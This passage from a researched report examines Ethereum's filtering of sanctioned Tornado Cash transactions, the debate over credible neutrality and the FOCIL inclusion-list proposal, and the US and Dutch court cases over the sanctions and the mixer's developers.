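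The same study trained a model to predict which blocks would contain sanctioned transactions. The relay and the builder were among the most useful predictors, while the block's trading profits (its MEV) were of little use. This is consistent with refusal depending on each company's policy. However, the model was weak and identified only 29% of the blocks that contained sanctioned transactions. Its overall accuracy was 99%, but only about 1% of blocks contained such transactions, so always predicting "no" would have been about as accurate.

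### Why users left when the transactions still went through

Wahrstätter and colleagues found that use of Tornado Cash fell by 84.3% within two months of the sanctions. Brownworth and colleagues found a 72% fall, with average weekly deposits down from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports a fall of more than 90% within a month. The 72% figure is lower largely because its baseline starts in January 2020, when few people used Tornado Cash.

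Boss and Bodó looked at all the Ethereum addresses that OFAC had sanctioned and found more transactions in the 5 to 20 days after a listing than in the same period before it. They suggest that owners may have been moving their money before anyone could block it. The difference was gone by 50 days.

The studies disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues find that, after an initial wave of withdrawals, every pool except the 100 ETH one held more on average than before the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues say Ethereum's pools had held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking.

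Neither description is quite right. The first again uses a baseline that includes 2020, when the pools were still filling up. The second conflicts with the study's own table of deposits and withdrawals. Since every deposit in a pool is the same size, subtracting withdrawals from deposits gives what is left:

| Pool | Deposits minus withdrawals, to June 2025 | ETH remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 ETH | 4,139 | 414 |
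| 1 ETH | 2,944 | 2,944 |
| 10 ETH | 1,531 | 15,310 |
| 100 ETH | 1,294 | 129,400 |
| Total | 9,908 | about 148,000 |

That is a drop of at least a quarter from the earlier level, but far less than two-thirds. The pools were much less busy but still large enough to hide in.

Refusals by relays and builders can't have caused most of the fall in use. People stopped using Tornado Cash in August 2022, but the relays only began filtering Ethereum's blocks with the Merge in mid-September. Cristodaro and colleagues found that use also fell by more than 90% on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, two blockchains with weaker ties to US companies.

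They blame the refusals by infrastructure companies, the wallets and other applications that blocked the Tornado Cash website or put warnings on it, and the well-known developers who distanced themselves from the project. Ethereum wallets and other tools often served the other two blockchains as well, so one company's decision could affect all three. On Ethereum, the number of first-time depositors had regularly exceeded 600 a week, and it fell by more than 90% within four weeks.

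Use and inclusion behaved so differently because a user needs several services to work at once, while a transaction needs only one willing block producer. To use Tornado Cash comfortably, a person needs a website, a wallet that will connect to it, and an exchange that will accept the money afterwards. If a typical user has a 60% chance of finding each one available, the chance that all three are available is 0.6³, or about 22%. Once submitted, a transaction has about a 99% chance of getting into one of the next 20 blocks, even if 80% of block producers refuse it.

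The same should be true of a compute network. If the popular gateways refused a workload, most casual customers would probably give up, but a determined customer who could reach the providers directly probably wouldn't. So a drop in the number of dangerous requests would be weak evidence that the most capable people could no longer run dangerous workloads.

A compute network would probably lose fewer ordinary customers than Tornado Cash did. A mixer becomes less private as people leave, which gives the rest a reason to leave too, but a rented GPU works just as well with fewer customers on the network.

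Cristodaro and colleagues found no clear recovery in user numbers on any of the three blockchains after the sanctions were lifted, though their data stop on 19 June 2025, only three months after the delisting. They also can't tell how many of the missing users had moved to other privacy tools. This matters for judging the sanctions, because a criminal who switched to another mixer would look the same in these data as one who gave up.

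### Does cooperation weaken with distance from the user?

Brownworth and colleagues conclude that participants cooperated less with the sanctions the further they were from the person making the transaction. Users reacted most, builders reacted less, and the validators who propose blocks reacted even less. The thousands of computers that store Ethereum's record made no visible effort to reject blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions. If this were a general rule, a government that wanted a compute network to refuse something should start with whoever is closest to the customer.

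The two ends of the chain support the rule, but the middle fits it badly. Relays are further from the user than builders, yet the largest relay was filtering from the day of the Merge, almost a year before most large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Boss and Bodó's averages don't line up with distance from the user either. Sanctioned transactions appeared in 1.08% of the average builder's blocks, 2.95% of the average relay's and 1.58% of the average validator's. Small participants tended to have higher rates and may count as much as large ones in these averages, so the exact order doesn't mean much.

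Participants at the same distance also behaved differently. Brownworth and colleagues found that the two largest validator operators, with 40% of blocks between them, regularly proposed blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions, while some smaller ones never did. Unlike builders, these operators did not change their behavior during the study. Stablecoin issuers differed too. Tether did not freeze Tornado Cash's money, though Wahrstätter and colleagues count 1,006 accounts that it had blocked by February 2024, compared with 211 for USDC.

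Three things explain the pattern better than distance: whether a participant could see the transaction, what refusing would cost, and how exposed it felt to US law. Relays and builders could see what they were refusing, and excluding Tornado Cash cost them little. Validators using MEV-Boost couldn't see a block's contents, so they could refuse only through their choice of relays, perhaps at some cost. Some still did, so the lack of visibility made refusal less precise but did not prevent it. Validators voting on a finished block could see everything in it, but they risked a penalty for withholding their votes.

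## The argument over neutrality, and the rules written to prevent filtering

The relays and builders that left out Tornado Cash transactions started an argument over whether anyone in their position should be able to exclude transactions. Many Ethereum developers thought not, and from 2024 they worked on a rule called FOCIL that would stop builders from doing so. In December 2026 they agreed to drop FOCIL from the planned upgrade.

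### Credible neutrality

Much of the case against filtering rests on credible neutrality, a principle Vitalik Buterin set out before the sanctions. A mechanism is credibly neutral if its design makes it easy to see that it "does not discriminate for or against any specific people" (Buterin, 2020). A rule that pays 2 ETH to anyone who mines a block is neutral, but one that pays Bob 1,000 coins for writing good code isn't, even if Bob deserves the money. Buterin gives four rules for such mechanisms: they shouldn't name particular people or outcomes, anyone should be able to check how they run, they should be simple, and they shouldn't change too often.

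People also have to believe that a shared system is neutral. Anyone who relies on it wants to know that others won't abandon it, so they need to know that others can see it is fair too. Buterin thinks a diverse group will agree on a neutral procedure more easily than on a particular blacklist.

OFAC's sanctions list breaks at least two of the four rules, because it names specific addresses and OFAC keeps changing it. But credible neutrality doesn't rule out every refusal. Buterin counts "any post that five people flag as being bad does not get shown" as neutral, so a public rule that applied to everyone might pass even if it blocked some transactions. He also rejects neutrality maximalism, his term for the view that people shouldn't do anything they can't do neutrally. Where no neutral mechanism exists yet, he would accept an imperfect one for a while, with safeguards such as a time limit.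 A short-lived block on the proceeds of one theft could arguably meet that standard.

Some supporters of neutrality go further and want Ethereum's base layer (the shared record and the rules for adding to it) to work like a common carrier. A common carrier is a business, such as a railway or a telephone company, that must by law serve anyone who pays the standard price. *Hegotá Headliner Proposal*, in which FOCIL's champions made their case to other developers, similarly argues that Ethereum should include every valid transaction under its own rules, whatever the companies that build blocks would prefer. One weakness of the comparison is that validators would take on a carrier's duty without its legal protection. The law that requires a telephone company to carry every call can also make exceptions, and it usually protects the company from blame for what callers say.

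The Ethereum Foundation (2026), the non-profit that was Ethereum's original steward, says it wants the network to withstand legal pressure. Its March 2026 mandate defines censorship resistance to include "technical resistance to extra-technical pressure, such as social mores or legal restriction". The mandate binds only the Foundation, which admits that it can't force changes to Ethereum.

Supporters of neutrality also fear that one list will lead to many. Once a relay has software that checks transactions against a list, adding a second list takes almost no extra work. Ethereum's validators live in many countries, and each government could ask for its own list. If the whole network enforced every list, it would carry only the transactions that no government objected to. *Hegotá Headliner Proposal* adds that a company could quietly bribe or pressure a few service providers to delay a competitor's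 transactions.

Events since 2022 offer little support for this fear. The compliant share of blocks fell far below its peak, OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list, and FOCIL's supporters concede that the dominant builders and relays now censor very few transactions. They argue that this could change suddenly, so Ethereum should have its defences ready. FOCIL's slow progress supports their argument, since a defence that takes more than two years to build would come too late if work began only in an emergency.

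### The case for letting operators refuse

Relays, builders and large validators are mostly companies, and their staff are subject to ordinary law. Telling a prosecutor that Ethereum's rules require neutrality would probably not help them much. Flashbots and ConsenSys both gave legal reasons for their refusals in 2022.

Operators also have a claim to choose whom they serve. The Ethereum Foundation's first principle is that users should have the final say over their own computation, assets and actions. Validators run their own computers and stake their own money, so it's hard to see why the principle should not cover a validator who would rather not process payments for North Korean hackers. The best answer is that validating is a paid public role that anyone can leave, while a user refused by every validator could not transact on the network. That answer is much stronger against refusal by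 all validators than against refusal by one. Filtering is also harder to defend as free choice when most validators leave the choice to a relay, as they did in 2022.

A network that treats all its users alike can still harm people who don't use it. The people whose money the Lazarus Group stole, for example, never agreed to Ethereum's rules. Defenders of neutrality can reply that the relays' filters did little for those victims, since they delayed a Tornado Cash transaction by about 20 seconds on average. Filtering the whole mixer also delayed people who used it lawfully.

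That reply is fair about the effects of refusing, but many people think it's wrong to help launder stolen money even if someone else will do it a minute later. On that view, an operator may refuse simply because it doesn't want to take part, whether or not the refusal stops anything. This supports a right to leave transactions out of one's own blocks, but not a right to make other operators do the same.

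### Filtering above the base layer

A middle position is that applications may filter while the base layer does not. According to EtherWorld, Buterin said that the base layer must stay impartial, but that people who use Ethereum needn't agree with one another, and that disagreement isn't censorship. When Uniswap and Aave blocked sanctioned addresses from their websites in 2022, the underlying contracts still accepted transactions from anyone, so someone who disliked a website's policy could use a different website.

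The Ethereum Foundation is stricter about applications, and objects to wallets that silently block certain contracts by default. It prefers to let users choose from several published blacklists, with a clear way to override them. Such blacklists protect users who want to avoid being cheated, but they don't stop a thief, who will choose a wallet without one.

People who want filtering can object that the compromise blocks ordinary users but not criminals, who know how to reach a contract directly. People who want neutrality can say that it gives applications too much power, and point to the collapse in use of Tornado Cash after its website went down. The Foundation shares this worry. It warns that a protocol can stay formally "pristine" while companies come to control the things people need, so it wants every route through an intermediary to have a usable alternative without one.

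It is also unclear whether relays and builders count as applications or as part of the base layer. They resemble applications because Ethereum's rules didn't require anyone to use them, but nearly all validators came to depend on them, as they do on the base layer. FOCIL's designers treated them as part of the base layer, and tried to stop builders from excluding transactions while leaving them free to arrange transactions for profit.

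### Leaving a transaction out and voting against it

In late 2022, when Ethereum had 400,000 validators, each one voted on a block every 6.4 minutes but proposed one only about every 55 days. Nearly all the refusals that year happened when validators proposed blocks.

Suppose instead that validators with 51% of the votes refused to support any block containing a Tornado Cash transaction:

1. A willing validator proposes block A, which contains the transaction.
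2. The refusing validators vote as if A had never arrived. When one of them gets to propose, it builds a new block, B, on top of the block before A.
3. Over the next few minutes, as every validator votes, the branch with B collects 51% of the votes and the branch with A collects 49%.
4. Ethereum's software follows the branch with the most votes. Even the willing validators' computers switch to B, and A drops out of the record.

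Every further attempt fails the same way, so the transaction never goes through. The proposer of A also loses what it would have earned, which gives other willing validators a reason to stop trying.

If validators refuse a transaction only by leaving it out of their own blocks, raising the share who refuse from 49% to 51% lengthens its average wait from 1.96 blocks to 2.04. If they also vote against blocks that contain it, the same increase keeps it off the chain entirely.

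Martin Köppelmann described this in October 2022, when the compliant share passed 51%. He warned that if the censoring validators stopped voting for other blocks, "they would eventually form the canonical, 100% censoring chain", according to Unchained. Basile Sportif, founder of the blockchain project Uqbar, thought the danger was close to zero. "Your dirty tx is going to get in just fine," he said, according to Haig, because the validators behind compliant blocks were still building on blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions.

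Sportif was right about what would happen. To vote against other people's blocks, validators would have had to change their software and risk their income. Ethereum pays validators for voting with the winning branch, so any group without a majority would have lost money. But Köppelmann's point was that only the validators' own choices prevented such votes. A government that could give orders to the largest staking companies might have changed those choices.

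In an earlier model by Yeo and Zhang, money alone could lead validators to gang up like this. A coalition that ignores some validators' blocks shares the rewards among fewer people, so everyone has a reason to join. Jiang, Yeo and Wen (2026), in *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship*, re-examined the model with a few large validators and found that the large ones can lose by joining.

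For example, suppose two validators hold 25% of the votes each, fifty others hold 1% each, and a coalition can shut out only two validators before users notice and the currency's price drops. Validators join in random order, and the coalition shuts out the last two. If both are small, the rest earn about 2% more. If one is large, it loses all its rewards. On average, the two large validators together earn about 49.7% of the rewards, slightly less than the 50% they would get by behaving honestly. They may therefore refuse to join, and without them the coalition may never reach a majority.

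Jiang and colleagues also found losses for large validators in simulations using the real distribution of stake on Ethereum and Solana, another large blockchain. The paper examines only this kind of attack and, despite its title, does not criticize the wider research on censorship. Its findings make a majority that forms for profit seem less likely, but have little bearing on companies that join because a government has told them to.

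### Destroying the censors' deposits

Some people on Ethereum proposed responding to a censoring majority by destroying the deposits of the validators doing the censoring. Earlier in 2022, Buterin said that he would consider censorship through voting an attack on Ethereum and would favour burning those validators' stake in response. Unchained's report could be misread as saying that he meant his own stake.

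Ethereum's software couldn't do this by itself. It automatically takes part of a validator's deposit for offences that anyone can prove, such as signing two different blocks for the same slot (the twelve-second period in which a validator may propose a block). A missing vote doesn't prove censorship, because the block might have arrived late. People would have to decide which validators were censoring, then publish a version of the software that restored the excluded blocks and deleted those validators' deposits. Every exchange, company and user would have to choose which version to run, and there would be two Ethereums until one fell out of use. With 400,000 validators, deleting the deposits of 51% of them would have destroyed about 6.5 million ETH.

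The threat of taking deposits is probably more useful than actually taking them. A staking company that expects to lose its deposits if it obeys a censorship order has a strong reason to stop validating instead of censoring transactions.

But carrying out the threat would harm the staking companies' customers, who would own much of the money and had no say in how the companies voted. It would also single out particular validators for punishment, which Buterin's first rule of neutrality warns against. A rule that applied in advance to every block, and that software could check, would avoid most of these problems.

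### How FOCIL would work

An inclusion list is a rule of this kind. It makes builders include transactions that validators have named. Thomas, Barnabé and colleagues (2024), in *Fork-Choice enforced Inclusion Lists (FOCIL)*, proposed Ethereum's best-known version in June 2024. "Fork choice" is the process by which the software picks a branch to follow. The current specification, by Thiery, D'Amato and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7805*, works as follows:

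1. **Naming.** In each slot, the software picks 16 validators as a committee. During the first nine seconds, each member publishes a signed list of transactions that are waiting in the public mempool, up to 8 kilobytes' worth. Members decide for themselves what to list.
2. **The deadline.** After nine seconds, other validators stop counting new lists. If a member has sent out two different lists, they ignore both.
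3. **Building.** The builder of the next block collects the lists and puts the transactions anywhere it likes in its block. The proposer is supposed to accept only an offer that covers every list it has seen.
4. **Checking.** The validators who vote look for listed transactions that are missing from the block. For each one, their software asks whether the builder could have added it to the end. It excuses the builder if the transaction was invalid, for instance because the sender couldn't pay the fee, or if the block had no room left.
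5. **Enforcement.** If the builder could have added a missing transaction, the validators don't build on the block's contents. The outer shell of the block can stay in the record, but its slot is empty and none of its transactions take effect.

FOCIL has validators vote against blocks for leaving out a transaction, relying on the same power that Köppelmann feared they would use against blocks for including one.

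One willing committee member is enough to get a transaction listed. If a share *q* of validators refuse it, each independently, a block can leave it out only when the builder and all 16 members refuse, which has a probability of *q*¹⁷. The average wait falls from 1/(1 − *q*) blocks to 1/(1 − *q*¹⁷):

| Share refusing | Average wait today | Average wait with FOCIL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 5 blocks | 1.02 blocks |
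| 90% | 10 blocks | 1.2 blocks |
| 99% | 100 blocks | 6.4 blocks |

These figures depend on most validators still enforcing the lists when they vote, including those who would never list a sanctioned transaction themselves. FOCIL protects users from filtering by builders and relays, but it would fail if a majority of validators refused to enforce the lists.

FOCIL also doesn't cover transactions that carry "blobs", the bulk data that other networks store on Ethereum. It is a poor fit for traders who need to keep a transaction secret, since listing it makes it public. *Hegotá Headliner Proposal* also acknowledges that a censor can get around the rule by producing no block, or by filling its block with junk so that no listed transaction fits. A censor that produces no block loses its reward. Filling blocks with junk quickly becomes expensive, because Ethereum raises its base fee by up to 12.5%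 after each full block, or about tenfold after 20 in a row.

### What happens to someone who still wants to refuse

FOCIL's rules would let a committee member leave Tornado Cash transactions off its list, but once another member had listed one, a builder would have to include it or give up the block. Voters would have to reject any block that left it out, or else vote against the rest of the network. An open network can therefore forbid its members to refuse, and the members can enforce this rule on one another without a central authority. A compute network could do something similar by confiscating part of a provider's deposit whenever the provider declined a job.

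This is why some critics saw FOCIL as a threat to validators. DL News' *Ethereum devs lock-in controversial censorship resistance proposal for coming Hegota upgrade* reports complaints about new risks for them, and *Ethereum's 2026 "Hegota" Upgrade Aims to Hardwire Censorship Resistance with FOCIL* (Oramas, 2026) mentions critics' legal worries. In 2022, a validator using MEV-Boost could at least say that it had signed a block without seeing its contents. Under FOCIL, its software would read the lists and vote down any block that left out a listed transaction.

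Supporters could answer that a validator with no choice about a transaction is less to blame for it. But a validator still chooses to run the software, and a court might not accept the network's rules as an excuse for breaking the law.

### Bribing the committee, and FairFIL

FOCIL doesn't pay its 16 committee members for listing transactions, but it depends on at least one of them doing so anyway. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists*, a 2026 paper by Patrick Spiesberger and Hannes Hartenstein, calculates that if all the members care only about money, someone could bribe the whole committee to ignore a transaction for less than €2 per block. That is still an improvement on current Ethereum, where about €0.10 would have been enough to keep the median transaction out of a block in late 2025.

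Spiesberger and Hartenstein blame the low price on a lack of accountability, since a member who leaves a transaction off its list faces no penalty and can't be shown to have done anything wrong. Their alternative, FairFIL, makes each builder publish the transactions it leaves out. The rules rank waiting transactions by tip to determine which ones the builder should have included. A committee then checks that the published list is complete, and the next builder must include everything on it or lose its entire block reward. Spiesberger and Hartenstein estimate that keeping a transaction out for several blocks would cost roughly ten times as much as under earlier proposals.

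The comparison assumes that nobody turns down a bribe on principle. Ethereum clearly has some people who would. The New York Fed study found that some builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions for reasons other than money. If one validator in ten would list a transaction regardless of the bribe, a committee of 16 would include at least one such validator 81% of the time. FOCIL should then work fairly well against bribery, though FairFIL would still be safer if principled validators became rare.

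FairFIL would be more lenient towards a builder who objects to a transaction, but only for one block. The builder could publicly decline the transaction and leave it to the next builder. If the next builder also objected, it would have to include the transaction or give up its reward. Two builders made more than 80% of Ethereum's blocks in 2024 and 2025, so a large builder would often build the next block too and face that choice itself.

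### From "must-ship" to dropped

Developers first considered FOCIL for Glamsterdam, the next Ethereum upgrade. In November 2025 they leaned towards moving it to the following upgrade, provided there was a "credible commitment" to include it, according to the Ethereum Foundation (2025). They confirmed it for that upgrade, now called Hegotá, in early 2026. In September, the Foundation's protocol team rated it one of two "must-ship" features out of 62 proposals, according to The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026).

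By then, developers were also worried that quantum computers could one day forge the signatures that protect people's accounts. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) wanted full protection by December 2029, on an upgrade schedule it called "quite aggressive". In November, a group called Ethlabs proposed bringing the work forward to 2027 and reconsidering FOCIL to make room for it, according to Basis Desk's *Ethlabs Proposes Ethereum Post-Quantum Pivot for 2027* (2026).

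On 3 December 2026, developers agreed to remove FOCIL from Ethereum's Hegotá fork. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), which summarises a report by Unchained, says that FOCIL's champions, Thomas Thiery and Jihoon Song, led the withdrawal. All six teams that write Ethereum's transaction-processing software supported the withdrawal. One developer called the design too complex, and another said it wasn't ready. Formal approval was due the following week.

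The lack of recent censorship probably made FOCIL easier to give up. For now, Ethereum has no rule against leaving out a transaction, so relays and builders can keep filtering.

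## 2022 to 2026: courts on immutable code and on the people behind it

Whether relays and builders had to leave out Tornado Cash transactions depended partly on whether OFAC had the power to sanction Tornado Cash's code. Six users challenged that power in a federal court in Texas in September 2022. They lost in 2023 but won on appeal in 2024, and the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in 2025. But courts in New York and the Netherlands have convicted two of the developers who wrote the code, and OFAC kept a third on the list.

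### What the sanctions law covers

The main statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Once the President has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the act allows him to freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. OFAC therefore needs a foreign person or organisation, property, and an interest that connects the two. These are usually easy to identify. For example, if a sanctioned Russian businessman has a bank account in New York, the account is property, and he has an interest in it because the money is his.

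All three were in dispute for Tornado Cash. OFAC reissued the sanctions in November 2022, adding support for North Korea as a ground for them. It described Tornado Cash as an organisation made up of its developers and a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose decisions are made by a vote of token holders, in this case holders of TORN. OFAC claimed that North Korea's hackers had used the software, but not that North Korea owned or ran it.

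The users replied that no such organisation existed and that nobody could own the immutable contracts or have an interest in them. They had ordinary reasons for using the mixer. Tyler Almeida had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him. Kevin Vitale had started using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency to his physical address.

### The Treasury wins the first round

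On 17 August 2023, Judge Robert Pitman of the Western District of Texas ruled for the Treasury in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury*. Precedent at the time required judges in national security cases to accept an agency's application of its own regulations unless it was plainly inconsistent with them, and OFAC had written its regulations broadly.

OFAC's regulations allow it to sanction an "association", which Pitman read in its dictionary sense as a group of people who combine for a common purpose. He noted that Tornado Cash had advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay contributors and set the pay of its relayers. These relayers are third parties who submit users' withdrawals for a fee, and are unrelated to Ethereum's relays. The users objected that many TORN holders had never voted or agreed to anything. Pitman answered that a company still exists even though many of its shareholders never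 vote.

The regulations also define property to include "contracts of any nature whatsoever". Pitman treated a smart contract as a unilateral contract, meaning an open offer that anyone can accept by meeting its terms. The users had compared smart contracts to vending machines to show that no human was involved, but Pitman used the comparison to support his own reading, since a vending machine is also an open offer to anyone with a coin.

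Pitman based his finding of a property interest on the fees. About 84% of Tornado Cash transactions went through a relayer, and those transactions earned TORN for the DAO. The users argued that profiting from something does not make it yours, since a power company earns more in hot weather but has no property interest in the weather. Pitman replied that the power company does own its equipment, and that the contracts were Tornado Cash's equipment.

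### Why the appeals court reversed

In June 2024, before the appeal was decided, the Treasury lost a large advantage when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges should stop deferring to agencies on unclear statutes and work out the best reading themselves.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett wrote for a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The panel decided the case on the meaning of "property", which dictionaries from around 1977 and a long line of Supreme Court cases define as something a person can own. Ownership requires some control, though not total control, and one of its most important parts is the right to keep other people out.

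Nobody has the right to exclude people from Tornado Cash's immutable pools. After a public ceremony in 2020 with more than 1,100 participants, the developers could no longer change or remove at least 20 contracts. OFAC could not keep people out either. Even under its sanctions, North Koreans were "not actually blocked from retrieving their assets".

The Treasury fell back on its own regulations, which list contracts and services as property. Willett thought that everything on OFAC's list was something a person could own, so adding "of any nature whatsoever" did not help. He also denied that the pools were contracts or services:

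- **Contracts.** A contract needs two parties, and a person who deposits money in an immutable pool has nobody on the other side. If the developers had ever made the public an offer, they withdrew it for good when they gave up control. A vending machine has an owner, who can restock it, move it or unplug it.
- **Services.** A service involves human effort, such as a lawyer's advice. The pools are tools that perform a task when a user sends them an instruction, and no human effort goes into each withdrawal.

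The Treasury also compared the pools to patents, which are property despite being intangible. Willett answered that patents, unlike the pools, have owners. He also disagreed with Pitman about the fees. The fees came from a separate, changeable contract that keeps the register of relayers, and went to TORN holders who had locked up their tokens to vote. The Treasury had not shown that any of those holders were foreign.

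This is a convincing reading of a 1977 statute, but it makes OFAC's power over a program depend on whether its developers kept a key. A developer who wants to keep code out of reach of sanctions therefore has a reason to remove the controls that would let anyone stop criminals from using it. Willett accepted that leaving some uncontrollable technology outside OFAC's authority has "real-world downsides", and said Congress would have to fix them.

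A statute about freezing property does not give OFAC power over everything it can discourage people from using, even if the sanctions scared most users away.

### What the ruling left open

The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that OFAC could sanction, or whether such an organisation had an interest in the pools. Fintech and Digital Assets' *Fifth Circuit Overturns OFAC Sanctions Against Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2024) notes that the decision therefore left the listing of Tornado Cash itself in place.

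The court had no need to rule on the sanctions on changeable contracts because, as Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains, the users sued over their use of the immutable ones. The law firm Sidley therefore goes too far in its *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) when it says that the court upheld the sanctions on changeable contracts.

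Willett's reasoning suggests how such a case might go. Someone who runs a changeable mixer can accept a customer's deposit, control it and pay it out, so the customer has someone to contract with. The developers of a changeable contract can also disconnect it to comply with sanctions. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) therefore treats as critical the distinction between contracts that an operator can update and contracts that nobody can alter. Many smart contracts have an upgrade key so that their developers can fix bugs, and the ruling gives those contracts little protection.

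The ruling binds courts only in the Fifth Circuit's three states, as Sidley notes, and it did not address relays, builders or validators. The money in a pool belongs to its depositors, and the Lazarus Group was separately on OFAC's list. An American relay operator who knowingly helped the group withdraw its money could still have been liable after the ruling, even though the pool was no longer sanctionable property.

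### The delisting

The Treasury did not appeal, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). On 18 March 2025 it asked Pitman, who was handling the case again, to limit his judgment to the immutable contracts or to pause while OFAC worked on a delisting. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list three days later, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the court. The delisting also covered the website, which the appeals court had not required, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. The fund, an advocacy group that had supported the users in court, complained that the Treasury still regarded Tornado Cash as an organisation it could sanction.

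The Treasury said it had "exercised our discretion", and did not say it had lost. It then argued that the case was moot, meaning a judge had nothing left to decide. The users suspected that it wanted to avoid a judgment so it could sanction Tornado Cash again later, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. Pitman shared their concern, and in late April he declared the designation "unlawful and therefore set aside" and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it (Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory* quotes the order). The order clearly stops the Treasury from reviving the old sanctions, but it is less clear that it would stop OFAC from sanctioning the people or the changeable contracts on new grounds, since no appeals court has said OFAC can't.

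A second lawsuit, brought in Florida by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, might have produced a conflicting appeals ruling. Coin Center argued, among other things, that the sanctions interfered with the right to support causes privately. Judge T. Kent Wetherell rejected the challenge in October 2023, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal* reports. Coin Center appealed, but after the delisting both sides agreed that the case was moot. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit vacated Wetherell's ruling and ordered the case dismissed, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*. *Van Loon* is therefore the only appeals court decision on the Tornado Cash sanctions.

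### Roman Storm

The dismissal of Coin Center's lawsuit did not affect the prosecutions of two of Tornado Cash's founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, as CryptoSlate notes. OFAC lifted its cyber sanctions on Semenov but kept him sanctioned under its North Korea programme, according to the DeFi Education Fund.

US prosecutors had charged both men in August 2023. Storm went on trial in Manhattan in the summer of 2025. The verdict form in the Southern District of New York's *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (2025) lists three counts of conspiracy, to launder money, operate an unlicensed money transmitting business and violate IEEPA. In August the jury convicted him of the money transmitting conspiracy but could not agree on the other two counts.

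The name of that offence is a little misleading, because prosecutors dropped the claim that Storm had failed to register a business before the trial began and relied on a part of the same law that forbids transmitting money known to come from crime. The main legal dispute is whether someone can transmit money without holding it. yyctrader reports in *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* that Storm's lawyers say his work was lawful because Tornado Cash never had custody of its users' funds, while prosecutors say he profited from money laundering. Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show which of Storm's activities the jurors thought were criminal.

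The sanctions count alleges that Storm kept operating Tornado Cash after August 2022, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. The pools would have run without him, so the charge presumably depends on parts that people could still manage, such as the website and the relayer system.

Storm's lawyers asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla for an acquittal in the autumn of 2025, and invoked the First Amendment at the end of their last written argument, according to Inner City Press (2026). To acquit Storm, Failla would have to find that no reasonable juror could have convicted him on the evidence. She heard arguments in April 2026, partly about venue, meaning whether prosecutors could bring the case in New York. Prosecutors pointed out that Tornado Cash reached Ethereum through a cloud service that had a bank in Manhattan. The defence answered that payments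 to a cloud service could not count as an act in aid of the conspiracy (Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*). If Failla threw out the conviction over venue, the question of custody would stay unanswered.

The judge had not ruled by late August, when she moved the retrial on the two undecided counts from October 2026 to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm's existing conviction carries up to five years in prison.

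In 2026 the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Failla, held that trading bitcoin for cash in person can count as money transmitting (Harris, 2026, *Second Circuit Affirms Broad Interpretation Of Federal Money Transmitter Laws*). The ruling does not help Storm much, but his lawyers can still argue that his case is different, because a person who swaps bitcoin for cash handles the customer's money.

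### Other mixers and their developers

Alexey Pertsev, the third founder, lived in the Netherlands, where police arrested him two days after the US sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He had argued that nobody could control the contracts once they were running. The judges replied that Tornado Cash worked the way he and his colleagues had designed it, and that if he had wanted the ability to act against abuse, he should have built it in. Pertsev appealed the conviction.

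Willett held for the Fifth Circuit that the code was beyond OFAC's reach because nobody could stop criminals from using it, while the Dutch judges blamed Pertsev for making it that way. The rulings are compatible because the Fifth Circuit's is about what counts as property and the Dutch one is about Pertsev's conduct before the code became uncontrollable. Giving up the key can therefore protect a program from sanctions while putting its author in a worse legal position.

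The developers of Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin wallet with a built-in mixer, also never held their customers' money, but they ran a server that organised the mixing and could switch it off. Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to run a business that transmitted criminal proceeds, and a New York judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four. Because they pleaded guilty, no jury considered whether running such a server amounts to transmitting money.

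Bitcoin Fog was an older kind of mixer that took custody of customers' bitcoin. The Rage reports the government's estimate that it processed about $336 million, including $78 million linked to darknet markets. A jury convicted its operator, Roman Sterlingov, in 2024, and he received a twelve-and-a-half-year sentence. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the conviction in September 2026. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the judges found that prosecutors had tied his conduct closely enough to Washington and had reliable forensic evidence linking him to the service. The decision has little bearing on developers like Storm, because Bitcoin Fog held its customers' money and Sterlingov's appeal mostly contested where he was tried and whether he was the operator.

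### A change in US policy

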